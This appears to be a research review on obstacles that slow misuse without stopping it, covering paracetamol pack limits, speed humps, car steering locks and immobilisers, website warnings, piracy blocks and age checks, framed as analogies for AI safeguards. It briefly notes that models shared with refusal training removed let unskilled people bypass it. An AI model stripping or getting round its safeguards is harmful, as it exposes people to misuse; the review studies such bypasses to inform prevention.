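*Restricting paracetamol in the United Kingdom to reduce poisoning* (Morgan and Majeed, 2005) reviewed 12 early studies. All three studies of liver units found fewer admissions, and five of six studies found fewer hospital admissions overall. But only three of the eight studies that looked at severity found less severe poisoning. Most of the evidence came from studies with short follow-up and no comparison group.

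Twenty years later, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, reviewed the existing systematic reviews and similarly concluded that pack limits reduced admissions for self-poisoning, with mixed results for deaths. Their finding on admissions comes mainly from Morgan and Majeed's review, so it adds little new evidence, but they also mention that later studies linked the limits to fewer deaths.

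The reduction in hospital visits may not have lasted. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, report that Oxford's general hospital saw an average of 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses a year before the change and 602 a year afterwards. These figures come from only one hospital, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that overdoses became smaller but became less frequent only briefly. *Pack size and paracetamol overdose* (2014), a commentary on the research up to then, describes the policy's effects as small.

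### Stricter limits in Ireland and changes elsewhere

Ireland introduced its own limits in 2001. Its largest legal packs were a quarter smaller than Britain's, and shops were supposed to sell only one pack per transaction. If smaller packs lead to smaller overdoses, Irish overdoses should have been smaller than English ones.

*Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2011) compared 4,858 overdoses at six English hospitals with 3,509 across Ireland between 2002 and 2007. The typical overdose was about the same size in both countries. Pack size still seemed to influence how much people took, because the amounts clustered at the contents of one legal pack and at multiples of it. In Ireland, 38 percent of overdoses equalled three or more packs, compared with 24 percent in England.

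Hawton and colleagues attribute the similar overdose sizes to people in Ireland using more packs. But they calculated the number of packs by dividing the tablets taken by the standard shop pack size. Overdoses of equal size will always come out as more packs where the packs are smaller, so this doesn't show that people in Ireland bought more packs in order to overdose.

Weak enforcement is a more useful explanation. After the Irish law took effect, researchers in Dublin were able to buy more than the legal limit in half of the pharmacies and most of the other shops they visited. Little had changed when they returned a year later. The comparison may also be biased, since many emergency patients in Ireland have to pay a fee. If the fee kept people who had taken small overdoses away from hospital, Irish overdoses would look larger than they were.

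Ireland's limits may have been better than no limits. Calls to the national poisons centre suggested that overdoses became smaller in the first two years. *Paracetamol self-poisoning*, by Casey, Geulayov and colleagues, also cites research in which Irish hospital admissions for paracetamol overdose fell after the law. The comparison with England mainly casts doubt on whether making packs even smaller helps further when shops ignore the rules.

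Sweden and Norway have both changed who can sell the drug. Casey and colleagues report that Sweden allowed shops other than pharmacies to sell paracetamol from November 2009. Poisonings, which had been declining, rose by more than 40 percent by 2013, and Sweden returned to pharmacy-only sales in 2015. Norway also allowed sales outside pharmacies, with a limit on pack size. *A one-year observational study of all hospitalized and fatal acute poisonings* found no significant change in hospital admissions for paracetamol poisoning in Oslo, although national sales of the drug had risen by 26 percent. Norway's pack limit might explain the different results, but so might many other differences between the two countries.

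The clearest result from Denmark concerns an age limit. Casey and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that allowing sales only to adults reduced poisonings with paracetamol and similar painkillers by 17 percent among people aged 10 to 17. Teenagers can easily get round this rule by using tablets from home or asking someone older to buy them, so it is another weak obstacle that seems to have had some effect. This result does not show whether Denmark's limits on pack size worked.

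Australia reduced its pack sizes in 2025. Admissions for paracetamol poisoning had grown by 3.8 percent a year between 2007–08 and 2016–17, according to *Paracetamol poisoning‐related hospital admissions and deaths in Australia, 2004–2017*. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, which studied patients in New South Wales, supports smaller packs because most of the admissions were for intentional poisoning and a smaller pack should limit what someone takes on impulse, but it considers them unlikely to prevent repeat poisonings. These predictions are based on the kinds of patients who reach hospital and don't measure the effect of the 2025 reduction.

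### Who gets round the limits

Three years after the British rules began, a London study found that 46 percent of people who came to hospital with an overdose had bought potentially toxic amounts against the spirit of the rules. Buckley and Gunnell cite this as a possible reason the benefits were "far more modest than hoped". They blame poor implementation rather than the idea of smaller packs.

Between 2008 and 2010, researchers in Gunnell and colleagues' programme interviewed 60 Oxford patients who had taken larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first seriously thinking about it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Just over half already had tablets at home. More than half took every tablet available to them, which is good evidence that a smaller supply means a smaller overdose.

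Some patients had deliberately got round the limits. Ten tried to buy more than the recommended amount in one transaction, and four succeeded. One of the four used an online pharmacy, which restricted its sales after the researchers reported it to the regulator. Nine patients bought their tablets in several transactions because they knew about the limit.

Of the 58 patients who answered, 52 said they would still have taken an overdose if the packs had been smaller. This fits the hospital figures, since the limits seem to have made overdoses smaller without preventing many of them. We can't estimate from the interviews how many people the limits stopped, because anyone who gave up would not have been in hospital to answer. The same is true of anyone deterred by the warnings printed on the packs. Of the 29 patients who had noticed the warning, none said it had put them off, and six said it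 had strengthened their decision.

A larger study by Casey and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many people use more than one pack. It covered overdoses at hospitals in Oxford, Manchester and Derby from 2004 to 2014. About 40 percent involved no more than one ordinary shop pack. Nearly a quarter involved more than the largest pharmacy pack holds, so most of those people must have bought several packs or built up a supply at home, though a few may have had packs left over from before 1998 or larger amounts on prescription.

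The most direct evidence on where the tablets come from is *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024), which asked 127 people who came to the Oxford hospital in 2022 how they had obtained their paracetamol. Seventy-seven percent had used only tablets that were already at home, 17 percent had bought them for the overdose, and 6 percent had done both. Those who bought tablets took about twice as many as those who used what was at home, and scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent. Of those who had bought at least some of their tablets, 71 percent needed the antidote, compared with 43 percent of those who used only what was at home.

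Most of the patients were young and female, and only 22 had relied entirely on tablets they bought, so these percentages may not apply to everyone who takes an overdose. But they suggest that the limits mostly help people who act quickly with whatever is in the house. People who go out to buy tablets are a smaller group at greater risk, and a limit on each pack does less to hold them back. So even a large reduction in the average overdose might prevent fewer deaths than one might expect.

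The limits probably reduced deaths in England and Wales. The two studies by Hawton and colleagues are consistent with a reduction of around a fifth to two-fifths, but the true figure could be considerably smaller because suicide was declining more widely and the limits had no visible effect in Scotland.

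## Obstacles to drivers and thieves: speed bumps, steering locks and immobilisers

People who discuss AI safeguards often call anything that slows misusers without stopping them a "speed bump". Drivers have little reason to try to defeat a real speed bump, so steering locks and immobilisers, which make a parked car hard to drive away, are a closer match. Thieves have been looking for ways past them since the 1960s.

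### Speed bumps

A speed hump is a raised strip of road that usually runs from kerb to kerb. The road safety review *Vision zero* gives its usual size as about 12 feet long and at most four inches high. The hump jolts cars that cross it, and the jolt is stronger at higher speeds. Every driver therefore has to lose a little time by slowing down or put up with a little discomfort, even after crossing the same hump a thousand times.

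Slowing drivers down is also enough to reduce the harm. According to research cited in *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention*, a study from Belfast, a pedestrian has a 10 percent risk of dying when hit by a vehicle at 24 mph, 25 percent at 32 mph and 50 percent at 41 mph. Delaying a thief doesn't reduce harm in the same way, because a thief who needs twice as long to steal a car still ends up with it.

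In Oakland, California, Tester and colleagues (2004) compared children injured by cars with other children. Those living within a block of a speed hump had roughly half the odds of injury. *Vision zero* reports an almost twofold reduction for residents and a 2.5-fold reduction for children, but the study covered only children, so the two figures can't reflect a difference between children and adults. This kind of comparison also can't rule out that streets with humps were safer for other reasons.

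*Vision zero* cites another study in which humps reduced injury collisions by 44 percent, twice the reduction at sites with only speed cameras. But *Installation of speed humps and pedestrian-motor vehicle collisions in Toronto, Canada* (Rothman, Macpherson and colleagues, 2015) described the evidence on pedestrian collisions as conflicting.

British cities have tried both 20 mph "zones", which have humps, narrowed roads or similar physical obstacles, and 20 mph "limits", which rely on signs and road markings. *Evaluating the citywide Edinburgh 20mph speed limit intervention effects on traffic speed* measured speeds on 66 streets before the city introduced limits and a year afterwards. Average speed fell by 1.34 mph, or 5.7 percent, which implies that drivers were still averaging about 22 mph. The limits had some effect, even though drivers could ignore them without immediate consequences.

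Grundy and colleagues (2009) found that cyclist casualties fell by 17 percent in London's 20 mph zones. *Cycling injury risk in London*, which cites that result, found a difference of similar size in injury risk between 20 mph and 30 mph streets.

The easiest way for drivers to avoid a speed hump is to take another street. The 17 percent figure covers only casualties inside the zones, so it doesn't show whether some of the danger moved elsewhere. In Edinburgh, traffic on the measured streets fell slightly after the limits came in. People may have driven less, or they may have switched to streets where traffic wasn't measured.

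### Steering locks on every car in West Germany

A steering lock holds the steering wheel in place once the driver has taken out the key. West Germany was the first country to require anti-theft devices of this kind. From July 1961, every new car and every new motorcycle capable of at least 25 km/h had to have one, and owners of existing vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to fit one. The rules allowed other devices, but the manufacturers all chose steering locks. Within a year, the whole car fleet had protection.

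The main evaluation is Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994). Thefts of all motor vehicles were 20 percent lower in 1963 than in 1960, although the number of vehicles on the road was growing quickly. Thefts per vehicle kept falling for several more years. For cars, the rate continued to fall through the 1970s, while thefts from inside cars rose steeply.

The original *Crime as Opportunity*, a 1976 Home Office study by Pat Mayhew and colleagues, reported a much larger effect, a 62 percent fall in German car theft between 1960 and 1963. Webb explains that this was a mistake, because the German police figures included motorcycles in 1960 but not in 1963. The same mistake probably inflates the 1976 estimate that the locks had prevented 2.6 million thefts by 1973, at a cost of about £70 each, since it used the 1960 theft rate as its baseline. Separate figures for cars begin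 only in 1963, so the locks' immediate effect on car theft is unknown.

Some thieves may have switched from cars to mopeds and motorcycles. By 1973, more of these were stolen than cars, and by 1980 they made up 70 percent of all vehicle thefts, compared with no more than 11 percent in Britain and the United States. The slowest mopeds were exempt from the rules, and the locks on motorcycles were probably easier to break. Webb thought the pattern could be strong evidence that thieves had made this switch.

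After West Germany made riders wear helmets, moped and motorcycle theft fell as sharply as it had risen. Britain had made helmets compulsory earlier, in June 1973. Over the next year, thefts of two-wheelers in London fell by 24 percent, from 5,280 to 3,997, while thefts of other motor vehicles rose by 35 percent. Mayhew and colleagues suggested that the law deterred spur-of-the-moment thieves because riding without a helmet now made them conspicuous.

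The helmet laws were not meant to prevent theft, and a thief could get round them by bringing a helmet. If the laws caused these falls in theft, then a large share of motorcycle thieves had not planned ahead.

German car theft did not rise again when motorcycle theft fell. Webb took this as support for an earlier suggestion that suddenly protecting every car had destroyed a culture of car theft among young people. That might be right, but the evidence is fairly indirect.

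### Steering locks on new cars in Britain

British manufacturers agreed to fit steering locks to all new cars from January 1971, and to new models a year earlier. Nobody had to add them to older cars. The agreement had no visible effect on the national total of motor vehicle thefts, which was 42 percent higher in 1973 than in 1969.

Mayhew and colleagues wanted to know whether the locks had failed or thieves were choosing cars without them. In 1969 and again in 1973, they sampled up to 40 recent car thefts from each of London's 23 main police divisions. Cars up to three years old accounted for 20.9 percent of the thefts in 1969 but only 5.1 percent in 1973, even though their share of the cars on the road had grown slightly. They estimated that the risk of theft for a new car had fallen to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk for an older car had nearly doubled.

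The agreement did not cover commercial vehicles or motorcycles, and the share of those thefts that involved new vehicles rose from 19 to 22.5 percent. If something other than the locks had made new vehicles safer, that share would probably have fallen too. The locks are therefore the likely reason for the change among cars.

It is less clear how much of the extra risk to older cars came from displacement. Car theft was rising quickly in London anyway, which would have made older cars less safe even without the locks, and Mayhew and colleagues attributed only part of the increase to thieves switching targets. But switching would have been easy, because about 63 percent of London's cars, some 1.2 million, still had no lock.

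A lock costing about £10 was therefore a good purchase for the individual owner, but it did little to reduce theft across London. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that real benefits would require securing "the whole class of property" at the same time.

They also predicted that the benefits would come later, as owners scrapped older cars. They expected 81 percent of London's cars to have locks by 1980. Thieves would then have to steal one in 13 unprotected cars a year, up from one in 32, to take as many as they did in 1973, which the researchers thought implausible.

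The later figures partly support this prediction. Webb reports that vehicle thefts in England and Wales increased only from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles between 1980 and 1990, while thefts from vehicles doubled from 154 to 319. The type of theft also seems to have changed, because a growing share of stolen cars were never found. Police usually recover cars abandoned by joyriders, but cars stolen for resale often disappear, so this suggests that the locks did more to stop casual thieves than professional ones. The measure is imperfect, since some missing cars are cases of insurance fraud and some recovered cars have been stripped of valuable parts.

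The United States also began by requiring steering locks in new cars, in 1969. Five years later, cars with the locks made up nearly 58 percent of cars on the road but 45 percent of those stolen. That difference can't all be credited to the locks, because newer cars are more likely to be kept overnight in a garage or a safer neighbourhood. The national rate of car theft also fell as soon as the rules took effect, but so did thefts from inside cars, which steering locks don't prevent.

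Any protection that steering locks gave in Britain did not last. Car theft surged there in the early 1990s. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office report (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), cites interviews with car thieves in Greater Manchester published in 1992. Twenty percent said they could get into a car and drive it away within 30 seconds, and another 18 percent said it would take up to a minute. Thieves may exaggerate their skill, but steering locks were evidently no longer much of an obstacle to experienced ones.

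### Immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser prevents the engine from starting without the correct key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and many manufacturers had begun fitting them a few years earlier. Because the rule depended on a car's build date, regardless of how attractive the car was to thieves, it gave researchers something close to a natural experiment.

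Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. They compared theft rates for cars built before and after the immobiliser became standard in each model, adjusting for the car's age and the calendar year. The device reduced a car's risk of theft by 72 percent. For cars without it, the risk was 26 percent higher once protected cars of the same model were on the road, although this estimate of thefts displaced from protected cars was imprecise. Subtracting this increase from the 72 percent reduction gave a net reduction of 46 percent.

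That was a working paper. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), put the net reduction at 40 percent, which is the better figure to use. It also estimated that preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars with the device at €50 each, or €1,700 in total.

The effect on total thefts depends on the share of cars with immobilisers, which the simple subtraction doesn't account for. If thieves would otherwise have stolen protected and unprotected cars at the same rate, the working paper's figures of 72 and 26 percent imply that total thefts would fall by 23 percent with immobilisers in half of all cars, and by 62 percent with immobilisers in nine out of ten. This is only a rough illustration, because the extra risk to unprotected cars would probably change as they became scarcer.

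Thieves can't see an immobiliser from outside, but a Dutch number plate shows a car's approximate age. Van Ours and Vollaard noticed that the last cars built before immobilisers became standard had a lower theft rate than slightly older ones, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected cars. That would be a small diffusion of benefits.

Morgan and colleagues compared seven places where immobilisers spread at different speeds. They estimated when half of all vehicles had one, then looked at police-recorded vehicle thefts in the five years before and after.

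| Place | Required in new cars from | Half of vehicles fitted by | Change in thefts, five years before | Change in thefts, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | Never | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
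| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Five of the seven places reached the halfway point in coverage in the same year, so something else around 2000 could have reduced theft in all of them. This is less likely because theft in the United States and Canada fell sharply about six years later, when they reached the same level of coverage. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001, and Morgan and colleagues think thefts of unprotected cars had cancelled out the benefit until then.

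England and Wales fit the pattern less well. Vehicle theft began to fall there in 1993, when fewer than 5 percent of vehicles had immobilisers, and it also fell among cars without any security. Burglary rose and fell at about the same time as vehicle theft, which suggests a more general cause. In two exploratory models, immobilisers accounted for between a quarter and a half of the overall fall in vehicle theft.

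According to Morgan and colleagues, immobilisers also led some of the remaining thieves to break into houses for car keys or rob drivers of them. There were far fewer thefts overall, but a burglary or robbery does more harm than the theft of an empty car. In the Netherlands, carjacking remained very rare.

### When the bypass became common knowledge

American law never required immobilisers. By 2015, they were standard on only 26 percent of Hyundai and Kia models, compared with 96 percent of other manufacturers' models. Even so, before 2020 insurers received about as many theft claims for Hyundais and Kias as for other cars, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a non-profit that analyses American insurance data.

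Theft claims began to climb in mid-2020 and then soared. ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates* reports that a technique for stealing the cars became popular on TikTok and other platforms. At their peak, claims for the most vulnerable Hyundais and Kias exceeded 37 a year per 1,000 insured cars, while the average across all manufacturers stayed below three.

The Highway Loss Data Institute attributes the increase partly to the videos. They are probably not the whole explanation, but these cars had lacked immobilisers for years without attracting unusual numbers of thieves. More people seem to have learned about the weakness, and copying the method took no particular skill once someone had demonstrated it. Sharing AI models with their refusal training removed raises the same concern, because people who download them don't need the skill to remove it themselves.

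In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering a software upgrade that prevents the engine from starting unless the key is in the ignition. It works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob. Upgraded cars also get a window sticker to warn off thieves.

Using data from 2023 and 2024, the Highway Loss Data Institute found that upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the upgrade, and 52 percent fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. Its earlier estimates, based on 2023 alone, were higher, at 53 and 64 percent (*Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses*, 2024). The analysis adjusted for differences such as the state, the model and the driver's age, but could not fully adjust for how careful owners were. People who bother to get an upgrade may also park in safer places.

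Vandalism claims were 50 percent higher for upgraded cars, probably because thieves still broke in and damaged the cars but often couldn't start the engine.

The upgrade took time to affect total claims. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports that theft claims for the two makes rose slightly between the first and second halves of 2023, from 11.5 to 11.7 per 1,000 insured vehicle years, and vandalism claims rose from 6.8 to 9.

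By December 2024, however, theft claims for eligible cars had fallen about 70 percent from their peak in mid-2023. The upgrade's direct effect is too small to explain this drop. Only about 40 percent of the eligible cars in the institute's records had received it, and a 46 percent reduction for 40 percent of cars would lower the total by less than a fifth. Hyundai and Kia reported that about 60 percent of eligible cars had the upgrade by July 2024, but even that would lower the total by only about 28 percent.

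Theft claims for cars without the upgrade had been falling too. Thieves may have given up on both makes because too many attempts were failing, which would be a diffusion of benefits. The craze may also have been fading on its own. The Highway Loss Data Institute thinks the upgrade and greater awareness both contributed, but its data can't separate their effects from a loss of interest among thieves.

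### Electronic theft and keyless cars

Immobilisers have lasted longer than steering locks did, but thieves eventually found ways past them too. Van Ours and Vollaard report that this took about ten years, and that the method required considerable preparation and technical knowledge. These requirements were therefore a much bigger hurdle for an occasional thief than for a professional.

When Morgan and colleagues wrote in 2016, equipment for defeating immobilisers was already available, but theft rates suggested that few offenders were using it. The researchers offered several possible reasons. There might have been fewer would-be thieves than in the 1990s, or cameras and number-plate recognition might have deterred them. The price of the equipment and the need to buy it in advance might have put off opportunists. The researchers worried most that casual thieves might not yet have learned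 what experienced ones knew, in which case thefts would rise as the knowledge spread.

Police-recorded vehicle theft in England and Wales rose by 3 percent in the year to June 2015, the first increase in two decades. Stolen scooters and motorcycles seem to have accounted for most of the rise, so it was weak evidence that electronic theft was spreading.

Keyless entry has since given thieves another electronic system to attack. Someone who buys a ready-made device needs money and a seller more than technical skill, so these devices could let people use a method they could never have worked out themselves.

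The amount of theft these devices have caused is harder to estimate. Police in the Australian state of Victoria recorded 25,153 car thefts in 2024, 41 percent more than the year before and the most in more than two decades, according to RACV's *How to pick the best steering wheel lock for your car* (2025). The timing is consistent with the spread of electronic bypass devices, but the total also includes thefts with the owner's own keys and thefts of older cars, so we can't tell from it how many thieves used a device.

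## Warnings and blocks that an internet user can click past

Website warnings are easier to bypass than immobilisers, which a thief needs equipment or a tutorial to defeat. The user usually only has to click "enter". Such warnings are the closest equivalent to an AI model's refusal that researchers have tested in experiments outside AI.

Getting around a blocked website takes more effort than clicking past a warning, because the user has to find another site or set up a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN sends the user's traffic through a computer in another location, so blocks based on the user's own location no longer apply.

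### Warnings on a decoy site

In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) tested whether warnings could keep men away from sexual images of children. For legal and ethical reasons, they used "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger, as a stand-in. They built a working bodybuilding site, advertised it on social media to Australian men aged 18 to 30, and placed a fake advert for a pornography site on it.

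The researchers randomly sent men who clicked on the advert either straight to the fake site's landing page or to a full-screen warning, which the men could click past to reach the same page. The researchers then counted how many tried to enter the site. Those who tried saw only a maintenance notice. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime prevention programmes, the men didn't know they were in a study.

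The same team ran two more trials with a similar design. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), the fake site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues used the "barely legal" site again and tested messages that encouraged men to seek help.

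| Trial | What men saw first | Number of men | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site (419 men) | No warning | 100 | 73% |
| | Harm to viewers, or harm to the people shown (two groups) | 74 and 65 | 51% to 62% |
| | Police can trace IP addresses | 81 | 51% |
| | The material may be illegal | 99 | 48% |
| Image-sharing site (528 men) | No warning | 102 | 60% |
| | Text about the law | 177 | 43% |
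| | The same text with an animation | 249 | 38% |
| "Barely legal" site, later trial (474 men) | No warning | 100 | about 73% |
| | Deterrent message with an image | 117 | 35% |
| | Therapeutic message | 120 | about 40% |
| | Therapeutic message with an image | 137 | 47% |

The published summaries don't give every percentage, so a few of these come from the odds ratios.

The warnings about the law and the offers of help stopped between roughly a quarter and a half of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter. That is a large effect for a screen that takes one click to dismiss. Warnings about harm seem to have had less effect. Of the men shown the weaker of the two harm warnings, 62 percent still tried to enter, and the group was so small that the difference from no warning could be due to chance. Adding pictures made no clear difference in either trial that tested this.

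The first and third trials may not be fully independent. Both had a control group of 100 men, and in both about 73 percent of that group tried to enter. If the trials shared a control group, and those men happened to be unusually keen to enter, both trials would overstate the effect.

The men who saw a warning had to click through one more screen than the men who didn't, and no group saw a blank or neutral screen. Some who saw a warning may have left because of the extra step rather than the message. The extra step probably isn't the whole explanation, since the warnings about the law turned away more men than at least one of the warnings about harm did.

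The results are harder to apply to people who want illegal material. The men in these trials reached the fake site by clicking on an advert while reading about bodybuilding, so most probably had only a casual interest in getting in. They may also not have known that the material might be illegal until they saw the warning, whereas someone who searches for sexual images of children generally knows that they are illegal. But that person has more to fear from the police, so a warning about tracing might affect him more.

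The trials also measured one decision on one site. They did not track where the men went next, and a man who clicked "exit" could have opened another pornography site a minute later. They also did not test whether a warning still works after someone has seen it many times.

### Warnings to people who were searching

A project on Pornhub in the UK partly addresses a limitation of the trials, because its users had typed in a search themselves. In February 2021 the site began warning anyone who used search terms associated with sexual images of children. In March 2022 it added a scripted chatbot called reThink, which directed people to an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity.

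Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report that the reThink chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times by the end of August 2023. It led to 1,656 requests for information (about one for every 1,700 displays), 490 visits to the helpline's website and at least 68 calls or online chats. Help offered this way evidently reaches very few people, though 68 conversations might still be worthwhile when the subject is so serious.

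Any wider effect would have to appear in people's searches. In July 2021, when only the warning was running, 0.101 percent of UK searches on the site triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot also running, the share was 0.080 percent, about a fifth lower. In July 2023 the site switched the chatbot off for four weeks, and the share was 0.0875 percent.

This pattern is consistent with the chatbot discouraging some searches, but there are reasons for caution. The evaluators had no comparison group and no data from before the warning appeared, so they couldn't separate the project's effect from other causes of a decline. The site also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off. After the chatbot came back, the share of searches was not significantly different from its level in the warning-only period, although this comparison covers only a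 few weeks.

The measure is also flawed because it counts only searches that contain terms on the company's list. If people learned which words set off the warning and used others, the figure would fall without any change in what they were looking for.

Behaviour within each session is somewhat more informative. Of the 2.2 million sessions that triggered the warning over one year, 82 percent triggered it only once, usually early on. In sessions with up to seven warnings, people made slightly fewer searches that triggered it towards the end. In sessions with eight or more, the warnings had no clear effect. Scanlan and colleagues identify 5,637 persistent sessions, about a quarter of one percent of the total, in which people kept searching despite the warnings.

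This does not show that 82 percent of people gave up. The sessions depend on a browser cookie, so someone who came back in a private window or on another device would count as a new session. Many people might also have intended to search only once. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have decided that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted and gone to another site.

But most didn't leave straight away. In about 800,000 sessions, the person's first action was a search that triggered the warning. These people then made far fewer searches than others who got a warning, but opened a similar number of videos on the site. Many therefore seem to have settled for legal pornography, at least for that visit.

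Requests for information from the chatbot also fell faster than the number of times it was displayed, and the evaluators say that the impact diminished most after the first three months. They suggest that the same people kept seeing the same message and had got used to it. About a fifth of those who used the chatbot typed their own messages instead of pressing its buttons, and it responded poorly in roughly half of the typed conversations that the evaluators examined. Some people who contacted the helpline were terrified that the police would come for them, while others only wanted the staff to get rid of the warning.

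A study of a police campaign against denial-of-service attacks comes closer to measuring harm. These attacks overwhelm a website or a home connection with traffic, and anyone can order one cheaply from an online "booter" service. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts that told young people in the UK who searched for these services that the attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) found that the number of attacks in the UK stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks in the United States continued to rise. A comparison between two countries can't rule out other causes. But the study counted attacks rather than clicks, so its figures would still include attacks by buyers who switched to a different booter service.

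### Blocking one site and blocking many

When a site is blocked, its users can switch to another one they already know. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this gets harder when many sites are blocked at once. In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers to block the Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They ordered blocks on 19 video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The pirated films stayed online throughout, and users could still reach them through an unblocked site, a copy of a blocked site at a new address, or a VPN.

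The blocks applied to nearly every internet user in the UK, so there was no ordinary control group. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all, whom the blocks would barely affect. The browsing records covered about three months before and three months after each block.

| Sites blocked | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal streaming |
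|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2012) | More visits to torrent sites | More visits | No lasting change |
| 19 (November 2013) | Fewer visits to file-storage sites, no fall for torrent sites | More visits | Up 8% |
| 53 (November 2014) | Fewer visits | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

Visits to the blocked sites fell by at least 80 percent each time, but where people went afterwards changed. Danaher and colleagues think this is because finding and learning to use a new piracy site takes effort, and the site might be hard to navigate or full of malware. People who lose one site probably know another, but they may not if they lose twenty, and a legal service then begins to look like less trouble.

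They considered whether people had instead taken the larger blocks as a sign that the authorities were getting serious about piracy. If so, visits to every kind of piracy site should have fallen. In 2013, visits fell only at file-storage sites. People often reached these through pages of links, and several of the blocked sites were such pages. Visits to torrent sites, which work differently, didn't fall. This favours the explanation that the blocks made pirated material harder to find, though the test is indirect.

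The contrast between blocking one site and blocking many is less sharp than it looks. The heaviest users of the Pirate Bay averaged 231 visits a month before the block and 12 afterwards. Their visits to other torrent sites rose from about 80 to 103, so the observed switching replaced only about a tenth of the lost visits. Some of the remaining drop would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next. The same problem affects the fall in other piracy after the 2014 blocks, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of that fall.

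The increase in legal viewing is more convincing, but the records end three months after each block, and people may have found new piracy sites later. Netflix had only just arrived in the UK in 2012, so users had a better legal alternative by the time of the larger blocks. The researchers' centre receives money from the film industry's trade association, but Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that he is guaranteed the right to publish regardless of what the studios say.

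Earlier research that Danaher and colleagues review suggests that the effect of shutting down a piracy site depends on whether the pirated files themselves are removed. When the American authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored enormous numbers of pirated files, film studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. Kino.to, a German site, only linked to files stored elsewhere. After it closed, new link sites replaced it and legal viewing didn't increase.

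Since January 2023, about half of American states have passed laws requiring age checks on pornography sites. Some sites comply, and Pornhub responded in many of these states by blocking all users, including adults. Other sites, often based abroad, ignore the law, so users can switch to a free site that doesn't check their age.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare states that had passed an age-verification law with a weighted blend of states that hadn't. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51 percent lower than expected. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply were 48 percent higher, and searches for VPNs were 24 percent higher.

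We can't subtract these percentages from each other, because each has a different starting point. Google's figures also don't show who is searching, so we can't use them to single out children, whom the law is meant to protect. But searches seem to be a fair guide to visits. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), found that searches closely followed independent estimates of traffic to the sites.

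A later study followed individuals' browsing and could therefore count hours. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, found that the restrictions reduced the total time people spent on adult sites by about 10 percent. They describe what happened to every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the leading sites:

- about 50 hours had always been on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there
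- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites through VPNs
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones
- 10 hours stopped

Obstacles affected only half of the viewing, and about a fifth of that half stopped. Most of the rest of that half continued on the same sites through a VPN, even though plenty of other sites didn't require one. So people don't always choose the easiest workaround, and many apparently cared enough about a particular site to learn how to get back to it.

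Differences between the piracy blocks and the age checks help explain their results. The 2013 and 2014 blocks cut off many leading piracy sites at once, through internet providers with 98 percent of the market, and users had a convenient legal service to turn to. The age checks did not cover half of the viewing, and the closest substitute for a restricted site was an unrestricted one with much the same content.

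### When a block teaches the bypass

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and the New York Times. People can get around it with a VPN subscription, which cost at most about $25 a month when Chen and Yang did their research. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they studied what people would do without even that small obstacle.

For a 2018 working paper, Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, nearly a fifth of whom already used a tool to bypass China's internet censorship. They chose two-thirds of the rest at random and offered them 18 months of free access to one of the best such tools, which took less than a minute to set up. Only 53 percent of students who received the offer alone ever activated it, despite six reminders. Of those who won a free video-streaming account at the same time, 86 percent activated that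 within a week, so the students hadn't simply overlooked the messages.

Those who did use the tool regularly spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

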